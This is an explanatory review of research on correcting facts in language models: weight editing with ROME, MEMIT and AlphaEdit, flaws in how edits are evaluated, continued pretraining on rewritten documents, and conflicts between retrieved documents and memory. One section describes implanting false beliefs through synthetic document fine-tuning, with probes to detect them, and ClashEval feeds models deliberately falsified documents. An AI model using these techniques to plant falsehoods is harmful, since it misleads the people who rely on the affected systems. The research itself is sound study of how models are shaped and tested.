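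One of their comparisons used three training sets with the same prompts and the same 302 refusals, varying only the share of known claims in the other responses. The model declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies after training on only known claims, 13 when half the claims were known, and 4 when none were. Training on claims beyond its knowledge had apparently taught it to write about people it knew little about. Interference can explain why a model forgets that Milan is in Italy, but this habit of answering seems a better explanation for invented details about an unfamiliar person. A company that fine-tunes a chatbot on expert-written answers could cause both problems at once.

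The main weakness of self-distillation for correcting a model is that it doesn't distinguish true beliefs from false ones. The held-out test contains only facts the model had right, so it measures how many true answers survive but not how many false ones do. Becker and colleagues point out that a model's knowledge can include false beliefs, and the frozen teacher has all of them. If the model learned in pretraining that a vaccine causes some disease, self-distillation will tend to preserve that claim, just as it preserves the fact that Milan is in Italy, unless a fine-tuning example contradicts it.

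## Editing a single fact in the weights

Self-distillation preserves a model's errors along with its knowledge, whereas model editing targets one error at a time. The best-known method is Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which Meng, Bau and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME calculates a change to one table of weights in one layer and leaves all other weights unchanged.

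### Finding the layer

GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights, completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". To find where in the model such answers come from, Meng and colleagues ran each prompt three times, a procedure they call causal tracing. In the first run they recorded all the internal vectors. In the second they added random noise to the input vectors of the subject, "The Space Needle", which made "Seattle" less probable. In the third they kept the noise but restored a single vector, at one token and one layer, to its value from the first run. The importance of that vector is

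effect = P(Seattle | noise, one vector restored) − P(Seattle | noise)

The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 factual statements. Restoring the vector at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring only a feed-forward contribution at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers in the middle of the model supply facts about a subject once the model has processed the subject's full name. This fits the view of those layers as key-value memories.

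Hase and colleagues showed in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) that tracing is a less reliable guide to where an edit should go. In *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026), Park and Jo therefore chose which layers to edit by trying edits and measuring the results.

### Calculating the change

A developer who wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris could use ROME, which treats W, the second weight matrix in a feed-forward layer, as a memory that maps a key to a value.

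- The key k stands for the subject. ROME puts the name after 50 short random openings and averages the vectors that reach W at the name's last token.
- The value v stands for the new answer. ROME searches for an output vector that would make the model say "Paris" if the layer produced it at that token. A penalty keeps the model's predictions after "The Space Needle is a" close to what they were, so that it still describes a tower.

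ROME then changes the table so that k produces v:

W(new) = W + Λ · (C⁻¹k)ᵀ, where Λ = (v − Wk) / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Meng and colleagues estimated the table C from Wikipedia text. It records how strongly ordinary inputs use each direction. Multiplying k by the inverse of C shifts the change towards directions that other facts use little. The change has rank one because all its rows are multiples of a single row, (C⁻¹k)ᵀ.

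Real keys contain thousands of numbers, but two are enough for an example. Let the layer's output be a score for Seattle followed by a score for Paris. W has the rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0), C has the rows (1, 0) and (0, 4), and the Space Needle's key is (2, 2). The current output is Wk = (5, 0), so the model outputs Seattle. The developer wants v = (0, 5).

C⁻¹k = (2, 0.5) and (C⁻¹k)ᵀk = 5, so Λ = (−5, 5)/5 = (−1, 1)

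The change therefore has the rows (−2, −0.5) and (2, 0.5), and the new table, W(new), has the rows (−1.5, 1.5) and (2, 0.5). For the Space Needle, W(new) gives exactly (0, 5).

Pike Place Market, also in Seattle, has the key (0, 2). Its scores move from (4, 0) to (3, 1), so the model still places it in Seattle. If the calculation had ignored C, the scores would have moved to (1.5, 2.5), and the model would have placed the market in Paris, along with the tower.

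### From one fact to thousands

ROME writes one fact at a time, and repeating it damages the model. On GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, its performance began to fall at 32 edits. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, developed an extension called MEMIT that writes a whole batch together. It puts the new keys side by side in a table K and the gaps between wanted and current values in a table R, and calculates

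Δ = R · Kᵀ · (C + K · Kᵀ)⁻¹

This balances storing the new facts against preserving the old ones, and a setting in C determines how much the old ones count. For a single fact, the formula reduces to ROME's with 1 added to the denominator. In the example above, MEMIT would move the Space Needle five sixths of the way, to (0.83, 4.17). It also spreads the change over several layers (the third to the eighth in GPT-J) so that no single table changes much.

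The usual test for both methods is CounterFact, a set of 21,919 false statements such as "Pierre Curie's area of work is medicine". Because the statements are false, a model that accepts one must have learned it from the edit. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the new answer a higher probability than the true one. The test repeats this comparison with paraphrased prompts, and also checks that the true answer is still more probable for neighbouring subjects, such as other physicists. The table gives results for GPT-J.

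| Method | New answer preferred | Also when paraphrased | Neighbours unaffected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 15.2% | 17.7% | 83.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, one fact | 100.0% | 96.6% | 10.3% |
| ROME, one fact | 99.9% | 99.1% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 facts | 50.2% | 50.4% | 50.2% |
| MEMIT, 10,000 facts | 98.9% | 88.6% | 73.7% |

After 10,000 edits, ROME scores at chance level. MEMIT scores very high, but the test is easy to pass. An edit that changes "physics" to "medicine" counts as a success if the model gives "medicine" a probability of 2% and "physics" 1%, even though the model would probably answer with some other word.

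The test also does not examine what the model writes about the rest of Curie's life. After a ROME edit, GPT-2 XL wrote that Curie worked with the physician Joseph Lister and was known for inventing the first vaccine. Meng and colleagues warn that a model will guess plausible new facts of this kind after a successful edit. Edits also share fine-tuning's reversal problem, so the reverse of an edited fact needs its own edit.

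### Ripple effects

When Lionel Messi moves from Paris Saint-Germain to Inter Miami, his league changes, and probably his country of residence, but his mother stays the same. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) calls these further changes ripple effects. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) uses an edit that changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syrian. The currency of his country should then be the Syrian pound, but his mother should still be Irmelin.

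Cohen and colleagues generated thousands of edits, each with questions about its consequences. They scored only edits that had worked, and only questions for which the model already had the necessary background knowledge. ROME, MEMIT and an older method called MEND averaged between 38% and 66% accuracy on these questions, depending on the model and the set of edits.

These averages include an easy category, questions that use another name for the subject, where accuracy was at least 86.8%. Accuracy was much lower in the other categories. With ROME on GPT-2 XL, the model correctly answered 26.5% of questions about facts that follow from the edit by a logical rule. For example, if the edit gives Prince a new brother, Prince is also that brother's sibling. The model correctly answered 37.9% of questions that required a further step from the new answer, such as identifying the profession of Prince's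 sibling.

ROME also damaged facts that should have stayed the same. Before the edit, the model correctly answered all the test questions about other facts on the same subject, such as Prince's mother. Afterward, it answered only 37.6% correctly. This is probably because ROME averages the key over random openings so that the edit takes effect in any sentence containing the name. The new value can then interfere with answers to other questions about that person.

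Ripple effects were harder to get right for famous subjects, which have more connected facts. On GPT-J, accuracy on the logical questions was 53.8% for randomly chosen subjects and 5.5% for popular ones. When edits failed, the models usually gave something other than the old answer. In a sample of 200 failures of ROME on LLaMA, 20.5% repeated the old answer, 45% gave an answer like "unknown", and 34.5% gave a wrong name or unrelated text.

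### Tests that supply the answer

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, found that many editing studies had also scored the edited fact itself too generously. These studies used teacher forcing, which feeds the model the correct answer one token at a time during the test. For example, the photographer Grete Stern married Horacio Coppola. If an edited model is asked whom she married and begins with "Walter", the test marks that word wrong but then supplies "Horacio". If the model now continues with "Coppola", it scores 50%, although a user would have received another man's name. The tests also cut off the model's answer at the length of the correct one, which hides anything false that follows.

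Yang and colleagues collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question sets and edited each model only on questions it had answered wrongly. In single edits of Llama-2-7b-chat, six methods scored an average of 38.5% when the model had to write its own answers, compared with about 96% on the older kind of test. Two methods that store edits in added modules lowered the average, scoring 1.2% and 21.6%. ROME scored 58.5% and MEMIT 55.2%.

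They changed the test conditions one at a time, using Llama-3-8b and 3,000 of the questions. Each row below includes the changes from the rows above it.

| Change to the test | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Older test, with the correct words supplied | 98.5% | 96.5% |
| The prompt includes task instructions | 93.0% | 90.7% |
| The model continues from its own words | 85.1% | 78.6% |
| Another model judges the whole answer | 78.3% | 70.4% |
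| The edited model decides when to stop | 55.6% | 52.9% |

The largest drop comes from letting the model decide when to stop. Some of these failures begin with the right answer. When asked who won the first Nobel Prize in physics, for example, one edited model correctly wrote "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" but then kept repeating it. The 78.3% figure is therefore a fairer measure of whether ROME changed the fact than 55.6%, but 55.6% is closer to what a user would experience.

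Much of this problem doesn't show up on CounterFact because its answers are so short. Park and Jo found that 98% of them are a single token for a Llama model, so those answers have no earlier words to supply. Under realistic conditions, ROME's success rate with Llama-3-8b was 87.7% on CounterFact but 69.1% on the new questions.

### A thousand edits in a row

A company that handles correction requests as they arrive would have to edit the same model repeatedly. When Yang and colleagues made 1,000 edits one after another, ROME's success rate under realistic conditions was 0.1% on all three models they tested, and MEMIT's was at most 0.2%. With both methods, accuracy on unrelated questions fell to between 0% and 2.8%. Constrained fine-tuning kept an average success rate of 40.5%, but it also seriously damaged unrelated answers.

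MEMIT did best when it made all 1,000 edits in a single batch, but even then its success rate stayed below 30%. In a smaller experiment with five batches of 20, each new batch disrupted the earlier ones. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) had already reported a steady decline on GPT-J with MEMIT, although ROME forgot almost three times as many of its earlier edits.

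The collapse can come well before the thousandth edit. He et al. used ROME to edit facts in Llama-2, then tested the model on the edited questions, paraphrases of them, facts that should have stayed the same, and facts that should have changed as a result of the edits. ROME's average score across the four tests was 44.8% after 10 edits and zero after 100.

### "Is" and "is not"

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, question whether even a successful edit teaches the model a fact. In one example, they edited a model to change the native language of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. They then had the model complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". If the model had learned the new fact, it should not answer "English".

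One study tested nine methods related to MEMIT on two models and four sets of edits, making 2,000 edits in batches of 100. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B and a version of CounterFact, the model gave the new answer in 98.2% of cases when the prompt ended in "is", and in 69.4% when it ended in "is not". The study also ran the test in reverse by editing in the denial "is not English". When asked what the language *is*, the model then said "English" in 81.5% of cases.

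The edit's location helps explain this. A model processes text from left to right, so its internal vector at "Darrieux" is the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not". The edit changes that vector to favour "English" in both cases, so later layers have to account for the "not". A corrective edit stating that Arve Hjalmar Holmen was not convicted of murder might therefore strengthen the link between his name and the crime.

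Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the new statements were true or false. With MEMIT on Qwen2.5-7B, 93.4% of edits succeeded in the usual test, but the model called only 37.3% of the new statements true. Since the statements are in fact false, the model may still be judging them by its old knowledge.

Their explanation is that edits exploit shortcuts. The calculation searches for the smallest change that produces the target word, much as an attacker might search for a tiny change to a picture that makes software misread it. It doesn't train the model to recognize when that word would be wrong.

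The results fit this explanation but don't establish it. Language models often handle negation badly without any editing, and the main results include no unedited model for comparison. The statement that all nine methods collapse on all four sets is also too strong. On Wiki-Counterfact, the edited Llama model responded to negation in the question, giving the new answer in 4% to 8% of cases after "is not", compared with 65% to 78% after "is". However, editing in a denial still implanted the denied claim in 34% to 56% of cases.

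### Protecting old facts and adding implied ones

Later methods try to repair specific weaknesses. *AlphaEdit* (2024) addresses the damage to other facts. It collects a sample of keys that the edit should not affect and finds the directions that these keys leave practically unused. A table P then removes everything else from the change, so that for every sampled key k₀

(W + ΔP) · k₀ = W · k₀

The layer's output for those keys stays the same however large the edit is. The method needs directions that ordinary text doesn't use. In the Space Needle example, ordinary text uses both directions, so AlphaEdit could not make the edit.

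*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (Suresh and Hariharan, 2026) largely confirmed the original scores. After 2,000 edits to Llama3-8B, the new answer was more probable than the old one in 99.3% of cases, and in 93.4% with paraphrased prompts. But the score for neighbouring subjects fell from 89.5% to 69.0%, so AlphaEdit's guarantee for the sampled keys did not protect all the facts closest to the edits. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits and declined after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also harmed the model's general abilities and its handling of unsafe requests. All the success rates come from comparing two probabilities, so they don't address Yang and colleagues' criticism.

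*ChainEdit* (Dong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) addresses ripple effects by also editing a fact's logical consequences. It extracts rules from a database, such as "the First Lady is the president's spouse", and keeps those that the model accepts. When a developer changes the president, it prompts the model for the new president's spouse and updates the president and First Lady together. With MEMIT on Llama-3-8B, accuracy on logical consequences rose from 18.6% to 58.7%, while success on the original edit fell from 99.8% to 90.0%. An improved version of MEMIT avoided nearly all of that loss.

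ChainEdit relies on information already stored in the model, so if the model has the wrong spouse, ChainEdit writes a second error into the weights. Some edits also have no single correct set of consequences. For example, if an edit makes Alice and Carol siblings, either might have been adopted by the other's father. In their main experiment, Dong and colleagues undid each edit before testing the next, so the results don't cover long sequences of edits.

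In a 2026 study, Park and Jo adapted MEMIT to masked diffusion models, which start with blanks and fill them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They scored edits by the text that the models generated. When they made 500 edits at once, mostly with one-token answers, success was 82% to 86% on one model and 93% to 95% on another. It fell sharply for longer answers because MEMIT had calculated the edits using only completely blank answers, not partly filled ones. Including partly filled answers in the calculation restored much of the performance.

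### Putting the correction in the prompt

A developer can also leave the weights unchanged and put the new fact in the prompt whenever it is relevant. Cohen and colleagues tested this by starting the prompt with "Imagine that" followed by the edited fact. This method scored 29 points higher than ROME on ripple effects with LLaMA, and more than 10 points higher with GPT-NeoX.

Their test always supplied the relevant fact, but Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the method that He and colleagues propose, has to retrieve it from a store of corrections, each written as a sentence. SCR adds a step to ordinary retrieval: the model decides which of the retrieved sentences, if any, is relevant, and only that one goes into the prompt. Without this step, a question about DiCaprio's mother could bring a stored sentence about his citizenship into the prompt, because the two closely resemble each other.

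He et al. compared SCR with ten editing methods. The models wrote their own answers, which counted as correct if the right name appeared within the first 30 tokens. AlphaEdit had the most balanced results of the editing methods on Llama-3.1-8B. The table compares it with SCR after 839 edits from WikiData and 1,301 from ZsRE, a set of factual questions.

| Questions about | AlphaEdit, WikiData | SCR, WikiData | AlphaEdit, ZsRE | SCR, ZsRE |
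|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 59% | 92% | 77% | 79% |
| The edited fact, paraphrased | 42% | 84% | 65% | 67% |
| Facts that should stay the same | 17% | 98% | 76% | 99% |
| Consequences of the edit | 14% | 35% | 14% | 41% |

On ZsRE, AlphaEdit almost matched SCR on the edited facts, while ROME failed almost completely. But AlphaEdit also changed about a quarter of the answers that should have stayed the same. It scored zero throughout on Llama-2, which He and colleagues attribute to settings tuned for Llama 3.

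SCR is weak on questions about the consequences of an edit, and answered fewer than half of them correctly. For example, to name the currency of DiCaprio's new country, the model has to combine the sentence in the prompt with what it knows about Syria. As with any retrieval method, the correction works only while the store is connected and the search finds the right sentence.

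## Further training on many rewritten documents

Continued pretraining is closer to full retraining than an edit or a correction kept in the prompt is. The developer trains the model on many documents about the corrected fact, and the results depend heavily on how many different ways the documents state it.

### One biography or five

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people to control everything a model was trained on about them. Each person had a birth date, a birth city, a university, a subject of study, an employer and a place of work. Software turned these facts into a six-sentence biography, always in that order. The researchers pretrained a small model from scratch on the biographies alone, with 540 passes through the data. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half the people and asked it the same questions about the other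 half.

The model had memorised the biographies. Given one up to the point where a fact began, it predicted the next token correctly more than 99% of the time. But it correctly answered only 9.7% of the questions about the second half of the people. It did best on birth dates, at 33%, probably because the date always came straight after the name. A model more than five times as large, trained for 1,350 passes, had the same problem.

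Allen-Zhu and Li then gave each person five biographies, each with different wording and sentence order, and accuracy rose to 96.6%. Rewording alone raised it to 41%, and putting the same sentences in five different orders raised it to 70%.

To find out why, they trained probes on the model's internal vectors to predict each fact at different points in a biography. With one biography per person, the probe predicted the employer correctly only about 2% of the time until the word just before the employer's name. The model had learned that someone with this birth date, birth city, university and subject works at Meta, but it had not linked the employer to the person. A question that gives only a name supplies none of those cues. With five shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted the employer almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of the six facts. In the terms of the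 WikiProfile test, the model trained on single biographies had encoded the facts but did not know them.

Training on varied biographies of some people also improved answers about others who had only one. Putting questions into pretraining instead of saving them for fine-tuning helped too, giving 86.6% accuracy even with a single biography per person. Allen-Zhu and Li recommend that developers rewrite rare but important text before pretraining, because fine-tuning is often too late. Anyone correcting a finished model can no longer do that, but can still try continued pretraining on varied text.

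### Study material from the model itself

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (2024) introduced an early method of this kind, EntiGraph. It lists the people, places and other things in a document, then has a language model write about how they relate to each other. GPT-4 turned 1.3 million tokens of source text into 455 million this way. Llama 3 8B's accuracy on questions about the sources rose by roughly the same amount each time the amount of synthetic text it trained on doubled. Training on all of the text produced 80% of the gain that the model would have made from having the sources available while answering, according to *Continually self-improving AI* (2026).

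Further training on rewritten documents can damage a model's other abilities. *SPA* (2026) reports lower scores on general tests after training only on 455 million generated tokens. The usual remedy is replay, which mixes ordinary pretraining text into the training data.

*Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025) introduces Active Reading, a method developed at Meta in which the model also decides how to rewrite each document. The model first proposes ways to study the document, such as putting historical events on a timeline. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the results become training text. In one version, the model is also told what it is studying for, such as a trivia competition, and it writes likely questions before proposing ways to study.

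Lin and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B on 3,449 hard questions from SimpleQA whose answers are in Wikipedia, and on questions about company filings. They compared training on the original documents with training on about 4 billion words of each kind of rewritten text, adding 10% ordinary text throughout.

| Training text | Wikipedia questions | Facts stated in company filings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.4% | 3.9% |
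| Original documents, repeated | 15.9% | 18.4% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% | 43.9% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% | 44.2% |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3% | 66.2% |
| Active Reading, aimed at the test | 66.3% | 61.5% |
| None, but with the right document in the prompt | 65.9% | 84.7% |

On the Wikipedia questions, Active Reading did as well as putting the right document in the prompt, partly because the 8B model without this training makes poor use of a document in its prompt. A 70-billion-weight Llama given the documents scored 90.6%. On the full set of questions about filings, many of which require reasoning, the best Active Reading score was 26.8%, well below the 44.4% that the 8B model scored with the document in its prompt.

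Active Reading produced more varied texts than the other rewriting methods, which fits what Allen-Zhu and Li found with biographies. Its advantage does not come from covering more of the answers, since the generated questions covered slightly more of them than Active Reading did.

### From a few thousand pages to all of Wikipedia

The pages behind the Wikipedia questions make up about 0.1% of the encyclopedia. When Lin and colleagues added 4 and then 16 times as many other articles to the training data, accuracy on the original questions fell substantially. The wrong answers were often plausible. For example, one model named Geoffrey Hinton as the 2010 winner of an award he had won in another year.

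They recovered the lost accuracy by making each training step 30 times larger and adding much more ordinary text, without training more on the target pages. In the largest of these runs, the target pages supplied 2.5% of the 839 billion tokens. Nobody has explained why ordinary text helps a model learn specific facts. It may restore abilities that the larger steps had damaged, or make the weights easier to change.

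The team then rewrote all 6 million articles, producing a trillion tokens, and trained Llama 3.1 8B on four passes through them and an equal amount of ordinary text. The resulting model, WikiExpert, answered 23.5% of SimpleQA questions correctly, up from 7.3%. The 405-billion-weight Llama scored 17.1%. On two sets of more common questions, WikiExpert gained only two to four points.

The further training reduced some of the model's general abilities. Its score on school mathematics fell from 54.4% to 48.6%, and on short programming tasks from 48.0% to 39.4%, even though half of the training text was ordinary. On the other eight tests, the largest drop was about three points.

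### Training and retrieval together

In the experiment by Ovadia and colleagues, retrieval did far better than training on several paraphrases. In *Synthetic Mixed Training*, Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether training on much more text would match retrieval. They trained an 8-billion-weight Llama on up to 700 million generated tokens about 265 long stories. Performance levelled off below that of retrieval whether the text came from EntiGraph, Active Reading, plain rephrasing or generated questions.

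Mixing generated questions with Active Reading documents in equal parts worked better, especially when each document focused on a particular question. Accuracy reached 68.2%, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. This method beat retrieval in five of six combinations of model and document collection. Combining it with retrieval beat retrieval alone in all six, by an average of 5.9 points.

Han and colleagues suggest that the model learns facts from documents and learns to recall them by training on questions. Their evidence is that training on questions about unrelated medical records also helped the model answer questions about the stories.

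### Does the new fact behave like an old one?

A model could pass all of these tests just by giving the new answer when asked, as many edited models do. *Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a model also uses the fact elsewhere and sticks to it. The researchers implanted falsehoods instead of corrections, because AI safety work sometimes involves giving a model a false belief on purpose. One falsehood was that cakes are usually baked at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F.

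For each of 24 falsehoods, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true. A language model then produced 40,000 news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on these, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web documents. They call this synthetic document fine-tuning, although the model learns by predicting text, as in continued pretraining. They measured what they call belief depth in three ways:

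- Generality is whether the model uses the claim when nobody mentions it, for example when it writes code for a smart oven or estimates a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness is whether the claim survives a challenge. In one test, the prompt told the model that its recent training contained something false and that it should reason from first principles. In another, Claude 4 Sonnet argued against the claim over four turns.
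- Internal representation is whether the model's vectors for the claim look like those for true statements. A probe trained on ordinary true and false statements makes the comparison.

Model editing with AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. AlphaEdit links one subject to one new answer, so the researchers had to break each description into single-sentence edits. The result is therefore weaker evidence about simple corrections, such as a date of birth.

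A persuasive prompt did much better on generality, but models often abandoned the claim when challenged. Models trained on documents mostly kept it and sometimes produced counterarguments using details from the invented world. Longer reasoning made little difference, at least up to about 1,200 tokens. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) trained models to accept whatever facts their prompt supplied. This worked better than ordinary prompting, but the models still abandoned these claims more easily when repeatedly challenged than models that had learned the claims from documents.

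Variety mattered here too. When all 40,000 texts were paraphrases of one description, the model did about as well on direct questions but much worse on generality. A developer who tests a correction only with direct questions would miss the difference.

Most of the implanted claims looked true on the standard probe, whether they came from documents or from a prompt. In a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama and trained new probes to tell them apart. These probes detected most of the false facts, but missed all of those about events after the model's cutoff and three of the five about earlier events. A probe may also pick up traces of the documents' style, such as their unusually frequent use of words like "surprising", so detecting a false claim does not prove that the model rejects it.

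### Facts that resist, and warnings that fail

Falsehoods that contradict basic knowledge were hard to train into the model. After training on documents about an inverse cube law of gravity, the model used that law to solve physics problems. But when asked to find the errors in a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false. It was much easier to train in an invented recent political event or a technical claim that sounds reasonable, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane.

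This is fairly good news for corrections, since a true statement usually fits the rest of what the model has learned. Popular myths are probably hard to correct, because the model has also learned from many documents that repeat the error.

Slocum and colleagues also put a warning at the top of every document, stating that it was false and had been written to mislead a language model. A longer version of the warning identified which parts were false. The warnings weakened the model's belief in only the most implausible claims. This adds to the concern that later models could learn the murder story about Arve Hjalmar Holmen from news reports that deny it. The comparison is imperfect, since the test documents presented the claim as true after the warning, while a news report keeps making clear that it is false. Even so, a developer correcting a model would be wise to train it on documents about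 Holmen's actual life that never mention a murder.

### Side effects on a finished chatbot

A model that reads thousands of documents about one subject tends to bring it up elsewhere. After training on a false account of the approval of Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, a model mentioned the drug when asked for advice on careers in health policy. Slocum and colleagues reduced this by adding ordinary web text to the training data and by starting each document about the subject with a marker that the model did not learn to produce. The model then learned to raise the subject mainly after the marker.

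Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, found a side effect closer to hallucination. Training a finished chatbot on invented documents made it more likely to treat other invented things as real. In one set of experiments, Qwen3-14B gave the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real before training and 53% afterwards. A model that treats a made-up name as real will probably invent facts about it more often. Starting each document with a marker removed much of this side effect but also weakened the behaviour the training was meant to produce.

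The damage seems to come from disturbing post-training, the stages after pretraining that turn a text predictor into a chatbot. Adding the documents before post-training caused much less of it. But the developer would then have to repeat the whole of post-training for every new set of corrections. Nutter and colleagues propose a shortcut called grafting. It trains a copy of the model from before post-training on the documents, then adds the change in that copy's weights to the finished chatbot:

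W(new) = W(chatbot) + [W(base, after documents) − W(base)]

Further training on many rewritten documents was tested on Qwen3-14B with five false claims. The "gap" is the difference between the probability the model gives to real things being real and the probability it gives to made-up things being real.

| Model | Belief in the false claims | General ability | Gap between real and made-up things |
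|---|---|---|---|
| Before training on documents | 9.8 | 78.9 | 87.3 |
| Documents added to the chatbot | 92.8 | 63.6 | 67.4 |
| Grafting | 81.8 | 78.1 | 80.5 |

Grafting produces somewhat weaker belief but avoids nearly all of the loss in ability. It also worked on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a model with 284 billion weights, but there it avoided only 37% of the drift towards treating invented things as real. That result comes from a single training run that taught the model a concern for animal welfare, so it is weak evidence about correcting facts.

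The other evidence on model size is encouraging. Slocum and colleagues found that implanted claims held equally well or better in larger models, from 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Han and colleagues estimate that a 14-billion-weight model needs 102 times as much generated text as source text to match retrieval, while a 1.7-billion-weight model needs 813 times as much. They extrapolated both figures from runs that stopped at about 50 times the source text.

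### The cost beside full retraining

Generating the 40,000 documents for one falsehood cost about 80 dollars. The model began to learn plausible claims after reading 1 to 5 million of the 20 million tokens. By comparison, *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (Öncel, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B was originally trained on about 15 trillion tokens.

| Training | Amount of text | What it covers |
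|---|---|---|
| Slocum and colleagues | 20 million tokens, plus web text | one false claim |
| Han and colleagues, largest run | 700 million tokens, plus web text | 265 stories |
| Active Reading | about 4 billion generated words | pages behind 3,449 questions |
| WikiExpert | 8 trillion tokens, half of them ordinary text | all of Wikipedia |
| Llama 3.1 8B, original pretraining | about 15 trillion tokens | everything the model learned |

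One 20-million-token correction takes far less text than full retraining, but 750,000 separate corrections of that size would need as much text as the original pretraining. WikiExpert used more than half that amount.

Computation gives a similar picture. Han and colleagues estimate the number of operations as

C ≈ 2MD + 6ND

where M is the number of weights in the model that writes the text, N is the number in the model that learns from it, and D is the number of generated tokens. With a 70-billion-weight writer, an 8-billion-weight learner and 700 million tokens, C is about 1.3 × 10²⁰. A single H100 chip could do this in 18.5 hours at its theoretical top speed, which real training does not reach. By the same formula, pretraining an 8-billion-weight model on 15 trillion tokens takes about 7.2 × 10²³ operations, or roughly 5,500 times as many.

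A developer could skip the rewriting and train on recent web pages as they are. Öncel and colleagues did this with six models and found mostly small gains. On true-or-false questions about events after its original training cutoff, Llama 3.1 8B changed 16.0% of its answers from wrong to right and 14.2% from right to wrong. Some of these changes are probably due to guessing. Training on 6 billion carefully selected tokens worked about as well as training on a broader set of 40 billion. Such training is a reasonable way to keep a model roughly up to date, but it does not ensure that the model learns any particular fact.

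The order of the training text may help correct outdated facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) continued the pretraining of Gemma 2 9B on dated records about people, with each person's recent records in chronological order. Accuracy on questions about current facts rose from 42% to 98%.

Developers who are about to pretrain a new model can include the rewritten text from the start, as Allen-Zhu and Li advised, but this does not help a model already in use. Moonshot, a Chinese company, rephrased factual text up to twice for its Kimi K2 model and got better results on SimpleQA, according to *How Rewriting Training Data Improved Kimi K2's Performance* (2025). The model has a trillion weights and was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens (*Kimi K2* technical report, 2025). At that scale, some extra rewriting adds little to the total cost.

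## When a retrieved document contradicts the model's memory

Researchers call it a knowledge conflict when a retrieved document gives one answer and the model learned another in training. A model that learned Nur-Sultan as the name of Kazakhstan's capital should follow a current page that gives Astana, but a newer model that learned Astana should ignore a page from 2021 that gives Nur-Sultan.

A model can therefore fail by keeping a wrong memory when the document is right, or by giving up a right memory when the document is wrong. Early studies disagreed about how readily models follow documents. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept their own answer about 47% of the time, while Xie and colleagues later found that models followed the document about 96% of the time. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) attributes the difference to the documents.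 Longpre's team had swapped a name in an existing passage, so the rest of the passage no longer fitted it, whereas Xie's team used fluent passages written to support the new answer.

### ClashEval

In *ClashEval*, Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) measured both failures with 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. Each question came with a document that contained the answer. The researchers first asked the question without the document to record the model's own answer, then asked it with the original document and with altered versions. In the altered versions, they multiplied doses, sports results and figures from the news by factors between 0.1 and 10, and moved years by up to a century. They changed names and places slightly, significantly or comically, so Bob Green could become Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface.

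The table covers cases in which either the model's own answer or the document was right, but not both. The remaining answers matched neither.

| Model | Wrong document: adopted it | Wrong document: kept right memory | Right document: adopted it | Right document: kept wrong memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 31.3% | 58.5% | 90.1% | 4.2% |
| Claude Sonnet | 40.1% | 43.6% | 88.1% | 5.1% |
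| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 49.0% | 38.8% | 86.0% | 7.4% |
| Llama 3 | 52.9% | 20.8% | 79.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.8% | 32.7% | 90.3% | 4.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 62.6% | 23.7% | 84.1% | 5.7% |

All six models replaced a correct remembered answer with a document's wrong one far more often than they kept a wrong answer when the document was correct. Claude Opus adopted wrong answers from documents about half as often as GPT-4o, and it used correct documents just as well. So a model can become better at rejecting false documents without rejecting more true ones.

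Wu and colleagues also report a "context bias" of 30.4% for GPT-4o, half the 60.8% in the table. The other models' reported context bias is also half their figure in the table. The lower figures appear to be shares of all conflicts, with equal numbers of right and wrong documents. Neither set of figures measures how often retrieval misleads a model in ordinary use, because the benchmark deliberately contains many false documents.

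Some of the questions are also faulty. One example gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require a speed of more than 700 kilometres an hour.

### One altered dose

One question was about the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for treating agitation in adults with psychiatric disorders. The reference document gave 30 mg. GPT-4o answered 20 mg without the document and 30 mg with the original document in the prompt, so retrieval corrected a wrong memory.

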